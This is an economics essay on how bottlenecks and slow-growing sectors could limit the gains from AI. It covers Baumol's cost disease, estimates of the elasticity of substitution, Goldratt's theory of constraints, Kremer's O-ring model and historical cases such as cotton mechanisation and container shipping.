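The industry figures also show that it is hard to predict which services will continue to have slow productivity growth. Baumol thought the nature of an activity determined this, and for some of his examples he was right. Labour productivity grew by 0.65% a year in education, 0.11% in hospitals and nursing homes, and not at all in state and local government. But he also listed retailing among the slow activities, and its productivity grew by 2.12% a year, slightly faster than in the goods sector. Between the first and second halves of the period, 15 of the 37 service industries switched between the fast and slow groups, 11 of them from fast to slow.

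### Slow industries that sell to other producers

In the haircut example, consumers buy both products. Oulton (1999), in *Must the growth rate decline?*, pointed out that other firms were the main buyers of many of the fastest-growing services at the time, such as accounting and consulting. He compared an economy that produces cars and haircuts with one that produces cars and business services, where carmakers use the services as an input and consumers buy only cars.

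Suppose that TFP grows by 3% a year in carmaking and 1% in the business services that carmakers buy. If a fifth of all workers are in business services, car output grows by 3.2% a year, which is the full 3% from carmaking plus a fifth of the 1% from business services. If half of all workers are in business services, it grows by 3.5%. Moving workers into the slower industry raises growth because productivity gains in carmaking apply to everything carmakers use, including the services they buy. Baumol fully agreed with this point in an interview with the economist Alan Krueger published in 2001.

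Oulton's result holds only if productivity in business services is rising, however slowly, and the industry's weight in the economy is growing. In his model, workers move into business services only if carmakers can easily substitute those services for their own staff (σ above one). If σ is below one, workers move from business services to carmaking and growth falls, though never below the carmakers' 3%.

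Oulton supported his argument with British data. He estimated that the shift towards financial and business services between 1979 and 1995 raised TFP growth by 0.08 percentage points a year, even though productivity in those services grew only about half as fast as in manufacturing. Hartwig and Krämer (2017), in *The Growth Disease at 50*, repeated the calculation with a newer international dataset and got the opposite result. Productivity in British financial and business services fell by 1.33% a year in the newer data, whereas it rose by 0.98% in Oulton's source. Hartwig and Krämer found that changes in the industry mix had lowered TFP growth in all six large economies they studied. The reduction between the start and end of the period ranged from 0.04 points in Germany to 0.58 in Britain.

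Oulton argued in *The Mystery of TFP* (2016) that falling productivity in business services is implausible, because firms do not normally keep getting less efficient. Hartwig and Krämer reply that these firms are small and face weak competition, but they also tested his objection by assuming that productivity in business services had grown as fast as the market economy average. The effect of the changing mix of industries then became positive in France, Germany and Japan, but stayed negative in Britain, Italy and the United States. Much of the remaining drag came from the decline of farming and manufacturing, where productivity was growing quickly. Oulton's mechanism therefore probably offsets some of the drag, but it has not generally been strong enough to reverse it.

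### What counts as output in a hospital?

Productivity figures are even less reliable for doctors and teachers than for consultants. Oulton called output measures for health, education, defence and public administration "meaningless". Statisticians can count operations or school hours, but measuring how many years treatment adds to patients' lives or how much pupils learn is much harder. If a hospital hires more nurses, performs the same number of operations and more of its patients survive, its productivity measured by operations per worker falls. Where national accounts value a public service at what it costs to provide, measured productivity can't grow.

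Duernecker and colleagues describe the same problem in restaurants, where measured labour productivity fell by 0.5% a year. If people switch to better restaurants that employ more staff per meal, and statisticians count the extra staff but not the improvement in the food, measured productivity falls even though actual productivity may have risen.

Errors like these make productivity growth in slow-growing services look slower than it is, so the true drag on overall growth is probably smaller than the measured one. But the cost disease would remain even with perfect measurement, because a school that wants the same number of teachers per pupil has to pay them more as wages rise elsewhere.

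### What is left of the mechanism if AI can do the slow work?

In Baumol's model, haircuts become expensive because barbers could be making shirts instead, and growth slows because the economy has only 100 workers to divide between the two sectors. Both results depend on labour being scarce and able to move between sectors. AI could supply new labour to both sectors, as Patel objected.

Patel is right within the model. Suppose the economy gains 900 machines, each of which can do one person's work in either sector. The same 100 people now get 909 shirts and 909 haircuts instead of 91 of each, so everyone is ten times richer. The cost disease is as severe as before, because haircuts still take up 91% of all labour, human and mechanical, and a haircut still costs ten shirts.

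This fits Baumol's own wording, since he concluded that growth would decline relative to the growth of the labour force. Extra human workers also need shirts and haircuts, so a larger workforce doesn't make the average person richer. Machines don't consume these things, so if their number grew by 20% a year and nothing else ran short, output per person would eventually grow at about that rate too, even if neither human nor mechanical barbers ever became more productive.

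Baumol's mechanism would still apply to services where customers pay for a person's presence. Suppose that 10% of spending today goes to such services, that people want them in fixed proportion to everything else, and that machines can do all other work without limit. Every worker would end up in these services, and output could rise at most tenfold, as under Amdahl's law. Hardly anyone cares whether a human prepares their tax return, but many parents would want a human to look after their children. Tastes can also change. Baumol noted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance that required far less labour.

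The mechanism would also persist where AI can do only part of a job. Software might write a nurse's reports but be unable to lift a patient, and lifting would then be the task where productivity grows slowly, as it does in haircuts. Jones gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do extremely fast, though people still have to decide which matrices to invert.

Even complete automation could leave a version of the cost disease in which computing power, not labour, is the scarce input. If chips were scarce, a company running robot barbers would have to pay as much for each chip as a drug laboratory does. Haircuts would become more expensive whenever the laboratory found a more valuable use for the same chips. But manufacturers can make more chips, so growth would depend on how quickly they could make them.

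Cowen's broader argument about five factors of production assumes that energy, official approvals and customers' time are complements to intelligence, and that their supply grows slowly even when intelligence is cheap. It doesn't depend on wages or barbers, and Baumol's model supports neither assumption. The slow sector in that model lacks only workers, and the fast sector releases plenty of them, which is how people in the example got 82% more haircuts. Unemployed programmers can retrain as barbers, but they can't substitute for energy or customers' time. The gains could therefore be smaller than in Baumol's example if these other inputs stay fixed, or much larger if AI helps to expand them.

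The measured drag of about a quarter of a point cannot settle this, because it comes from spending moving between industries, most of which had enough electricity and permits. The industry data do give some support to Cowen's narrower point that hospitals, schools and local government will use AI badly. Their measured productivity has grown slowly since the 1940s, even though they acquired computers as other industries did.

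## How easily can one input take the place of another?

If AI made cognitive work unlimited and nothing else changed, output would rise by 19% at an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 and by about 158% at 0.7. Economists have published estimates at both ends of that range, but they have mostly measured how easily capital can replace labour rather than how easily one task can replace another, because firms record their spending on wages and equipment but seldom on each task.

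### Machines and workers

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 published studies. The average is 0.9 when each study gets equal weight, close to the value of 1 that many economic models assume for convenience. But the estimates show strong signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers report the results that look convincing and leave out the rest. Noisy data are bound to produce some negative estimates, which researchers tend to discard because a negative elasticity makes little sense in theory. They tend to keep estimates that are too high by the same amount, because those look plausible. Of the 39 results closest to the usual threshold of statistical significance, 30 were just above it and nine just below.

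Correcting for this bias lowers the average to about 0.5. When Gechert and colleagues also gave more weight to studies that compare industries rather than countries and that use data on both wages and the cost of capital, the average fell to 0.3, with an upper confidence limit of 0.6. They acknowledge that the choice of best methods is subjective, so the 0.3 is easier to dispute than the 0.5.

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, started from individual factories, using US manufacturing censuses that each cover more than 180,000 plants. Wages differ from place to place, while machines cost roughly the same everywhere. Labour took a larger share of a factory's costs where wages were higher. If σ were 1, that share would not change with wages, because a factory facing 10% higher wages would use 10% more capital per worker. The size of the difference implies a σ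 of 0.3 to 0.5 within a plant. High local wages might reflect better workers or technology, so Oberfield and Raval also used wage differences that stem from climate and landscape, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant, and found similar results.

For manufacturing as a whole they found a higher σ, between 0.5 and 0.7, because customers substitute too. When wages rise, goods from labour-intensive factories become more expensive, and buyers turn to goods from more automated ones. In a simplified form,

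σ of an industry = (1 − χ) × (σ within plants) + χ × (elasticity of shifts between plants),

where χ measures how much factories differ in their use of capital. It is zero if they all use the same mix, and one if some use only machines and the others only people. In 1987 χ averaged about 0.1. With a σ of 0.43 within plants and an elasticity of 2.9 for shifts between them, the formula gives 0.68, which is the industry average that Oberfield and Raval report. An industry can therefore be more flexible than the factories in it.

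Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity*, studied US industries with a production function that also includes the goods and services firms buy from one another. According to Jones and Tonetti, he found a σ of around 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour.

These figures lump computers together with lathes and warehouses. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, separated them using data from nine European countries for 1996 to 2020. Jerbashian found that information technology and intellectual property together are substitutes for labour, with a σ above one, while traditional capital is a complement. For all capital combined, σ is below one but rising. AI has more in common with software than with lathes, so this seems to weaken the bottleneck argument.

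### From capital and labour to tasks

Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as an upper limit on σ between tasks. Suppose a company has to pack and deliver each parcel once. More packing cannot make up for less delivery, so σ between the two tasks is zero. But if wages rise and the company buys a packing robot, it will use more capital and less labour, and an economist would measure a positive elasticity between them. The measured elasticity reflects both changes in how much of each task firms do, which depend on σ between tasks, and switches from people to machines within a task, which do not.

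Jerbashian's result is compatible with this reasoning. Software that takes over a clerk's paperwork makes software and labour look like close substitutes, even though doing more paperwork can't replace lifting a patient. But an upper limit above one doesn't establish that σ between tasks is below one.

Young's work gives some support to the idea that firms move many tasks between people and machines. He found that the measured productivity of capital and labour trade off against each other, and suggested that such moves might explain this. Jones and Tonetti calculate that in US private business from 1950 to 2023, the productivity of labour by this measure rose by 2.3% a year while that of capital fell by 1%. Capital's productivity presumably fell because firms spread machines over more tasks, leaving less capital for each, and not because the machines got worse.

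However, the upper limit depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that either a person or a machine does each task alone. If every task instead needed one worker with one laptop, firms could never replace labour with capital. Economists would then measure a σ of zero between the two, even if the tasks were good substitutes for each other, as a video call often is for a meeting. The more people work jointly with AI, as Coey suggests they do, the less we can infer about tasks from estimates for capital and labour. A σ of 0.3 between tasks is therefore a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it.

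### Research teams

Evidence on research comes closer to measuring substitution between tasks. Benjamin Jones describes a 2019 study in which he and Ahmadpoor estimated how different people's contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that these contributions were complements in every field, and the median field implies a σ of about 0.5.

At that value, a team's output is the harmonic mean of its members' contributions, which lies close to the weakest. If two equally important members contribute 1 and 9, the team's output is 1.8, whereas the ordinary average would be 5. Increasing the stronger member's contribution from 9 to 90 would raise output only to about 2.

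The study varied the people and not the machines, so it shows only that a brilliant scientist can't fully make up for a weak colleague. The same may not be true of AI, because a system that writes the code might also check the colleague's work. Extending the result to AI requires assuming that the complementarity comes from the tasks themselves.

Benjamin Jones thinks it does, and proposes testing this by checking whether progress in a field exploded after people became vastly better at some important research task. He cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of particle physics, which points out that computers radically improved key tasks there, yet people still do a large share of the important ones. This suggests a low σ, although, as with economic growth, nobody knows how the field would have progressed without computers.

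### The income that goes to computers

Computers are a test case on the scale of a whole economy. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, and businesses use computers almost everywhere. Yet Jones and Tonetti show that computers' share of US private business income has fallen. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then dropped to 3.0%.

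If σ is below one, computing's share should fall as its price falls, because firms don't increase their use of computing enough to offset the lower price. If the price falls to a quarter of its earlier level and σ is 0.5, then relative to other inputs, firms use twice as much computing and spend half as much on it. Charles Jones, in slides for a talk, likewise attributes the falling share to rapid price declines and weak links.

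The direction of the change fits this account better than its size does. If computing had become 100 times cheaper since 2000 relative to other inputs, and nothing else had changed, its share would have fallen from 4.3% to less than 0.2% with σ at 0.3. With the same price drop, a fall to only 3.0% would imply a σ of about 0.92.

The gap probably arose because firms kept finding new tasks for computers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better machines reduce capital's share of income, while automating more tasks raises it. The second effect was evidently larger during the dot-com boom, because the share rose even as prices fell. A modest decline since then is compatible with either a low σ and a lot of new automation or a σ near one and very little new automation.

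The decline could also have causes unrelated to σ. The 4.3% figure comes from the height of an investment boom, so some decline was likely anyway. The figures cover information processing equipment, and firms may have shifted some spending from equipment to software. Income from other sources may also have grown faster for unrelated reasons.

The evidence is much stronger against a σ well above one. At σ = 1.5, the same hundredfold fall in price would have raised the share of computers from 4.3% to about 31%, and new uses would have raised it further, but the actual share stayed far below 31%.

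### More time to adjust

A factory with 50 sewing machines needs about 50 people to run them, even if wages change next month. When the machines wear out, the owner can buy a different kind. Substitution should therefore be easier in the long run, and the evidence supports this. Gechert and colleagues found that explicitly short-run estimates of σ are about 0.4 lower than long-run ones, other things being equal. Oberfield and Raval followed the same plants through several censuses and found a short-run σ of 0.21 and a long-run σ of 0.34.

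The estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 need no further allowance for time. Places with high wages in 1990 mostly still had high wages in 2000, so the factories Oberfield and Raval compared across places had already had years to adapt, and σ was still below one.

But these factories were choosing among known ways of making things. Producers can also redesign the product around whatever is scarce. A medical device company short of approvals might develop one adaptable device and seek a single approval for it, instead of five approvals for five separate models. Each approval would then serve more patients, even though the regulator had no more staff. We can't tell from past data how far such redesign could go, because few companies have had a reason to try it.

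### Inventing a way around

High prices also influence what people invent. In the economist Daron Acemoglu's theory of *directed technical change*, inventors weigh two incentives. A scarce input is expensive, so customers will pay well for inventions that get more output from each unit of it. An abundant input has more users, so inventions that work with it have a larger market.

Oberfield and Raval built a version of this theory to see how it would affect their estimates. Those estimates come from comparing places, which leaves out invention because a new machine on sale in Ohio is usually on sale in Texas too. In their model, if σ is below one with existing technology, invention raises it towards one but never beyond. At σ = 0.9, unlimited cognitive work would still raise output to 38 times its old level with nothing else changing. The model does not predict how close to one σ would get,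 or how soon.

Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti's simulations don't let research shift toward the tasks that hold back output, because new ideas improve machines by the same percentage at every task. In the simulations, a machine that lifts patients improves no faster than one that adds up figures, even if lifting is the only task holding back output. Coey expects intense incentives to direct research at such tasks.

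The criticism is stronger when σ is lower, because spending then shifts faster towards the bottleneck as other tasks get cheaper. If lifting patients came to take up 90% of spending and adding figures 10%, a small improvement in lifting would raise output nine times as much as the same percentage improvement in adding.

Labour has been growing more expensive for a long time, so history offers some evidence of how inventors respond. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business since 1950, people's productivity at the tasks they still do, including the effect of general improvements to all tasks, has fallen by about 0.1% a year. Machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. These figures assume a σ of 0.3 and rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms had automated in each period, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic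 measurement". If the figures are roughly right, inventors responded to expensive labour mostly by giving more tasks to machines, and did little to make people better at the tasks that remained.

Directed invention would help most with bottlenecks that a machine can take over, and less with legal ones such as drug approval. Clancy also pointed out that a century of automating expensive work has not sped up growth.

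### Intelligence as the abundant input

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related argument in an October 2024 essay. He proposed thinking about intelligence in terms of marginal returns, the economists' term for the extra output from one more unit of an input. He wrote that one should ask "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

Amodei expects other inputs to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he thinks intelligence will make it possible to work around many of those limits later. Laboratory animals, for example, grow at their own pace however clever the scientist is. But a clever scientist might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or build an instrument that collects the missing data. AI might also help improve the clinical trial system. Amodei regards only the laws of physics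 as absolute limits, but he doesn't expect the others to disappear completely. Experiments will still take time, some data will still be lacking, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits will still slow things down.

Benjamin Jones took up the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" and quantified those returns. In his model of a laboratory with a fixed budget, making machines 1% better at the tasks they already do speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. Labour accounts for about two thirds of that spending, so the gain is at most about a third of 1%, and it shrinks as the machines improve. At σ = 0.5, even infinitely capable machines would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, with microscopes, materials and buildings accounting for the rest, progress would be at most 1.44 times as fast.

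These low limits don't refute Amodei, because Jones's calculation assumes that machines get better at their present tasks while people keep theirs. Amodei expects AI to take over more of the work, or to change the method so that a slow step is no longer necessary. In Jones's model, too, progress can speed up enormously once machines are both highly capable and able to do most of what researchers do now. The two disagree largely about how many of the remaining tasks need a laboratory, a patient or an official, and how long it would take to find a way round them.

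### From small changes to enormous ones

Economists estimate σ from ordinary variation, such as wages that are somewhat higher in one town than in the next. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* explains why such estimates may be a poor guide to what happens if AI makes some kinds of work thousands of times cheaper. Barnett had modelled work that people can do remotely and work that they can't as very good substitutes, so that an abundance of remote work could raise output hugely. The comment argues that today's elasticity for the whole economy isn't enough to establish whether a bottleneck exists.

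A hypothetical care service has 100 clients, and its nurses can make 60 home visits a week. Each client needs a visit at least once every five weeks, and phone calls can replace the other visits. To take on ten more clients, the service only needs to make more calls, so an economist who studied this expansion would conclude that calls are an excellent substitute for visits. The same is true up to 300 clients. At that point, each client gets only the minimum number of visits, and no number of extra calls would allow the service to take on another client.

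Estimates based on small price changes can also understate how easily one input can replace another. If calls became 5% cheaper, the service would have little reason to reorganise. If they became almost free, it might call every client each morning, spot illnesses earlier and find that one visit every ten weeks was enough. The same 60 visits a week would then serve 600 clients.

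## When does removing a single constraint bring a large gain?

Once the care service has 300 clients, extra phone calls are useless, but hiring a nurse to make 20 more home visits a week would let it take on 100 more clients. A manager who understood this would spend money on nurses instead of extra calls. The bottleneck argument therefore has an optimistic side, because removing a constraint that holds back everything else can bring a gain much larger than the cost of removing it.

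In manufacturing, this idea is called the *theory of constraints*. The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt popularised it in his novel *The Goal* (1984). Suppose a factory can cut 100 parts an hour, paint 40 and pack 90. Faster cutting only adds to the pile of unpainted parts. Goldratt advised managers to find the slowest step, keep it running without interruption, match the other steps to its pace, and then expand it if it is still too slow. A second paint shop would double output to 80 parts an hour. A third would raise it only to 90, because packing would then be the slowest step. Adding painting capacity can therefore raise output to at most 2.25 times the original level.

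### Finding the constraint in a national economy

A factory manager can find a bottleneck by looking for the biggest pile of unfinished parts, but a government has no such visible sign. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed a method for developing countries to find the constraint whose removal would help most. Many of these countries had spent the previous 15 years adopting long lists of market reforms, with very uneven results. They argued that a government should concentrate on that constraint because it can push through only so many reforms.

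They start from a standard growth model, in which

growth = e × (r(1 − τ) − ρ).

Here r is the return on investment, τ is the fraction of it that investors expect to lose to taxes or seizure, ρ is the cost of finance, and e measures how willing people are to postpone consumption. Growth can be low because investments earn little, because investors can't keep what they earn, or because finance is expensive. Each of these problems has several possible causes. Low returns, for instance, may come from bad roads, a lack of skilled workers or a lack of new products. The analyst works down this tree of causes, ruling them out one at a time.

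A one-point rise in r(1 − τ) raises growth exactly as much as a one-point fall in ρ, so the formula alone contains no bottleneck. A bottleneck appears when the terms affect one another. Better roads make more projects worthwhile, but if a country's savings are fixed, firms compete for them and drive up interest rates. The cost of finance rises with the return, so growth does not change.

Hausmann and colleagues concluded that Brazil was in roughly this position around 2000. Brazil and El Salvador both saved and invested little and had poorly educated workforces. To find out whether savings were scarce in each country, they looked at what people were willing to pay to borrow. In October 2001, the average interest rate on loans, after inflation, was about 45% in Brazil and 6% in El Salvador. Brazil had also borrowed so heavily abroad that foreign lenders charged it a large premium. Salvadoran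 banks had more money than local firms wanted to borrow, and lent some of it in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans working abroad sent more money home, investment did not rise. More savings would thus have helped Brazil but done very little for El Salvador.

The diagnosis for El Salvador is less convincing. Hausmann and colleagues ruled out high taxes, economic instability, weak property rights, poor infrastructure and rigid labour laws, and concluded that the country lacked profitable new products to replace cotton, coffee and sugar. But they had no price that directly measured a shortage of ideas, and a cause missing from their decision tree would have produced much the same evidence.

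The same difficulty would arise with many of the bottlenecks that economists expect to limit AI. Official approvals, for example, have no market price, so an analyst would have to look at waiting times or at how much companies spend to avoid needing approval.

Development agencies took up the method quickly. According to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Rethinking the growth diagnostics framework*, the Asian Development Bank and other multilateral development banks have adopted it, and by 2009 analysts had applied it to 15 African countries. In *Getting Out of the Rut*, Leipziger and Zagha, then World Bank officials, wrote that tackling the one or two most binding constraints is "easier said than done". According to a Williams College summary, a report by the economists Felipe and Usui warns donors against treating the method as another silver bullet. The method's popularity is little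 evidence that the diagnoses were right, because nobody can observe how the same country would have grown if its government had followed a different diagnosis.

### When success rates multiply

In Goldratt's factory, the slowest step limits how many parts come out. A careless step can also ruin parts that all the other steps made well. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, turned this into a production function:

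Y = k^α · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · n · B.

Here n is the number of steps, k is capital, α is capital's share of income, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital if nothing goes wrong. Each q is the average fraction of its full value that the product keeps after one step. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the step perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%.

If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, the whole process succeeds 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Perfecting one step raises this to 63%. Perfecting nine raises it to 95%, and all the remaining failures come from the tenth. Perfecting any step increases output by the same 5.3%, but the first adds about three good products per hundred attempts and the last adds five. A company that has perfected nine steps therefore has more reason to perfect the tenth than it had to perfect the first.

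These ten steps all start out equally reliable, so none is a bottleneck. If one of them instead succeeded only 20% of the time, the whole process would work in fewer than 13% of attempts. Perfecting the other nine steps would raise this to 20%, whereas making the weak step as reliable as the others would raise it almost fivefold, to 60%.

Kremer's formula implies a weaker bottleneck than it seems to. Because the success rates multiply, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is one, and a 1% improvement in any step's success rate always raises output by 1%. The gain from improving a step is capped only because its success rate can't exceed 100%. Cowen's picture of a group held back by its worst member fits the model best when everyone else is already close to perfect.

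Reliability also determines which products are worth attempting. If each step succeeds 99% of the time instead of 95%, a ten-step process works 90% of the time instead of 60%, and a 100-step process works 37% of the time instead of 0.6%. Kremer uses this to explain why countries with skilled workers make more complicated goods. His evidence is a list of patterns that fit the model, such as the large gaps in output per worker between rich and poor countries, and he acknowledges that each could have other causes.

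Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs are no substitute for a good one. Checking the work can weaken this assumption. Suppose a product takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success. If someone could inspect the product after every step and repeat a failed step without losing earlier work, the company would need only about 5% more work than with a perfect process. Without these inspections, it would need 67% more, because it would have to restart the whole process after each failure. AI that makes mistakes is therefore much less of a bottleneck where people or machines can check its work cheaply.

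### Cotton from the spinning wheel to the power loom

The British cotton industry is the classic case of one bottleneck replacing another. Before spinning was mechanised, it took most of the labour, even when weavers didn't use John Kay's flying shuttle, a 1733 invention that could speed up weaving. *Textile Manufacturing* estimates that it took four to eight people at spinning wheels to supply one hand-loom weaver. In the traditional account, the shuttle caused a shortage of yarn, which led inventors to mechanise spinning. The shuttle's role is doubtful, because cotton weavers in Lancashire made little use of it until after James Hargreaves invented his spinning machine, the jenny, in the mid-1760s. It also did little to speed up work on the narrow cloth that most of them wove.

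The jenny, Richard Arkwright's water frame and Samuel Crompton's mule had all appeared by the end of the 1770s. Harley, in *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution*, used company accounts and other price records to work out how much each stage added to the price of a standard piece of cloth. The figures are in shillings, adjusted for the cost of living.

| Period | Price of cloth | Raw cotton | Added by spinning | Added by weaving |
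|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1782–85 | 49.0 | 11.4 | 31.5 | 6.1 |
| 1796–1800 | 30.9 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| 1806–10 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 1811–15 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| 1826–30 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

In the early 1780s, spinning accounted for 64% of the price of a piece of cloth and weaving for 12%. By the late 1790s, spinning added 23.3 shillings less to the price. The price itself fell by only 18.1 shillings, mainly because weavers and their employers now received 4.8 shillings more per piece. Weaving, the new bottleneck, therefore absorbed about a fifth of the saving from cheaper spinning, and nearly all the rest went to buyers.

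High pay drew workers from other trades into weaving, which brought the weaving margin down after 1800. War then closed export markets and pushed the margin lower still, but it doubled again when the markets reopened. Machines still had little effect at this stage. The number of weavers in Britain peaked at almost a quarter of a million between 1810 and 1820, according to Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*.

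Allen argues that the high pay also encouraged inventors to build power looms, an example of directed invention. Edmund Cartwright spent about £30,000 on his design without making it commercially viable. William Horrocks's loom of 1803 was the first to succeed, even though its shuttle crossed the cloth only 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. But factories could run looms for 12 to 14 hours a day and employ women at lower wages. A new machine for preparing the thread also let one weaver with an assistant run two looms. Power looms averaged about 100 crossings a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860. Harley finds that power looms had no important effect on cloth prices until the mid-1820s, some 40 years after yarn became cheap.

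The industry had grown enormously in the meantime. *The Industrial Revolution* puts Britain's raw cotton imports at 4.8 million pounds (by weight) a year in the early 1770s, 25 million in the late 1780s, 56 million in 1800 and 136 million in 1810, before they fell to 51 million in 1813 during the war. Raw cotton could easily have become the next bottleneck, but its price barely changed between the early 1780s and the late 1790s, while imports rose about fivefold, and later fell sharply. Planters in the American South expanded production using enslaved workers, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin made it much quicker to separate the fibre from the seeds.

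Cotton cloth cost 80% less in the late 1820s than in the early 1780s. Cheaper spinning accounted for almost three quarters of the reduction and cheaper weaving for only 4%. The effect on the British economy was much smaller. Harley thinks the industry was too small, and its links to other industries too weak, to speed up national growth much at first. Even in the 1830s, cotton made up only about 8% of GDP.

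### Containers and the ports that had to change

Until the 1950s, dockworkers loaded most general cargo piece by piece, as sacks, barrels and crates. In *The Box*, Marc Levinson (2006) gives the example of a truckload of medicine sent from Chicago to Nancy, France, around 1960. Shipping it cost about $2,400, roughly half of it for handling in the two ports. In 1956, the trucking magnate Malcom McLean sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. Loading cost less than 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo on an ordinary ship.

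Containers made loading about 37 times cheaper. But if port handling was half the cost of a journey, even free handling could only halve the total. The estimated effects on trade are much larger than this suggests. *Estimating the Effects of the Container Revolution on World Trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2013) compares countries that began using containers at different times. Among 22 industrial countries, it associates containers with a 320% increase in trade between two countries in the first five years after both had adopted them, and 790% over 20 years.

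Containers also reduced theft and delays, which made it practical for manufacturers to buy parts from distant suppliers, so the gain could well have exceeded the saving on handling. But 790% is probably too high an estimate of their effect. Countries presumably built container ports when they expected trade to grow, and some of that growth would have happened anyway. Hummels (2007), in *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization*, found no clear fall in ocean freight prices during the first decades of container shipping, partly because fuel became much more expensive in the 1970s.

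The shipping container was useful only once many other things had changed. Ports needed cranes and large open yards, which the old docks in Manhattan and London lacked, so much of the traffic moved to places like Newark and Felixstowe. Shipping companies had to agree on standard sizes, which took most of the 1960s. On the US Pacific coast, the dockworkers' union accepted new machinery in 1960 in exchange for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. American regulators long set freight rates by type of goods, which made little sense for a container that could hold anything. Congress relaxed the rules for railways, lorries and ships between 1980 and 1984, more than 20 years after McLean's first voyage. Cheap loading gave companies and governments a strong reason to make these changes, but they were still slow to come.

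### Fast and slow suppliers

In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) looked across American industry for the pattern seen in cotton and shipping. They argue that a new product often needs several inputs to improve together. Better engine software and sensors could not produce a mass-market electric car until batteries improved too. Lithium-ion batteries largely removed this obstacle and also made possible products that few people had foreseen, such as drones that inspect buildings.

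Acemoglu and colleagues studied 462 manufacturing industries over five-year periods from 1977 to 2007. For each industry, they calculated the average and variance of its suppliers' growth in total factor productivity (TFP). The variance measures how unevenly the suppliers improved. An industry's own TFP grew faster when its suppliers' average growth was higher, and more slowly when growth was more uneven across suppliers. Doubling the variance was associated with TFP growth about 0.9 percentage points lower.

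Rapid progress in one input still helps an industry, though less than balanced progress would. Suppose two industries each have two equally important suppliers. In the first, both suppliers' TFP grows by 10% over five years. In the second, one supplier's TFP grows by 20% and the other's doesn't grow at all. The baseline estimate implies that the second industry's own TFP will grow by about 0.7 points less than the first's. But if one supplier speeds up from 10% to 20% while the other stays at 10%, the industry gains about four points from the higher average and loses only 0.2 points from the imbalance.

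The variance of total factor productivity growth across manufacturing industries roughly tripled between the early 1970s and the 2000s, largely because computers and electronics improved so fast. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if the variance had stayed at its 1977–87 level, US manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast as it did in 1997–2007. They also find that uneven progress in other industries has held back some industries, including surgical and medical instruments.

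Such a large effect needs strong evidence, but the evidence is mixed. A shock that hits an industry and its suppliers together could produce the same correlation. To guard against this, Acemoglu and colleagues predicted American suppliers' growth from that of the same industries in France, Germany and Britain, and got similar results. The results also held when they left out computers and electronics. They found the same pattern in patents, with industries patenting less when the fields they drew on had advanced unevenly. But when they excluded the patent class that contains computing, the estimated effect on patenting shrank by about 90% and was no longer statistically significant.

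The data are a more serious problem. Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, point out that the main dataset looks very different from other productivity data and doesn't show the well-known changes in American growth since the Second World War. When they repeated the analysis with better data on broader industries, uneven progress among suppliers seemed, if anything, to be good for growth. Broader industries could hide some of the imbalances, so this result doesn't refute the idea, but the study by Acemoglu and colleagues cannot establish that bottlenecks caused the productivity slowdown. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves call their estimates suggestive. They also predict that overall productivity will rise rapidly if the lagging industries catch up, and checking that prediction would be a much better test.

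The gain from removing a constraint also depends on who buys the constrained good. Firms spend about half their revenue on goods and services from other firms, according to *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*. If every firm becomes 1% more productive, each also gets cheaper inputs, and total output eventually rises by about 2%. A constraint on something that most firms buy, such as electricity, therefore reduces output more than an equally severe one on something that only households buy.

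### What a large gain requires

Removing a constraint brings a larger gain when it takes up a large share of cost or time. Spinning made up 64% of the price of cloth, and port handling made up about half the cost of sending medicine to France. The device company gained far more from faster approvals once approval took up its whole year. But cost share is a poor guide when workers and machines cannot move between steps. Even if painting were 1% of the factory's costs, more painting would still raise output to 2.25 times the old level.

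In such a factory, the gain from removing one constraint depends on how much output the next one allows. Suppose the device company's plant can build only five devices a year. Once design is instant, halving approval time would raise output from four devices a year to five, not eight. Clancy's "billion little bottlenecks" limit gains in this way. But Amdahl's law implies that a technology that improves many steps at once can bring a large gain even where no single improvement would.

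Freed inputs must also be able to move to the next constraint. The cotton industry could grow for decades without a good power loom because so many people took up weaving. If a guild had limited the number of weavers, more of the saving from cheap yarn would have gone to existing weavers, and less cloth would have reached buyers.

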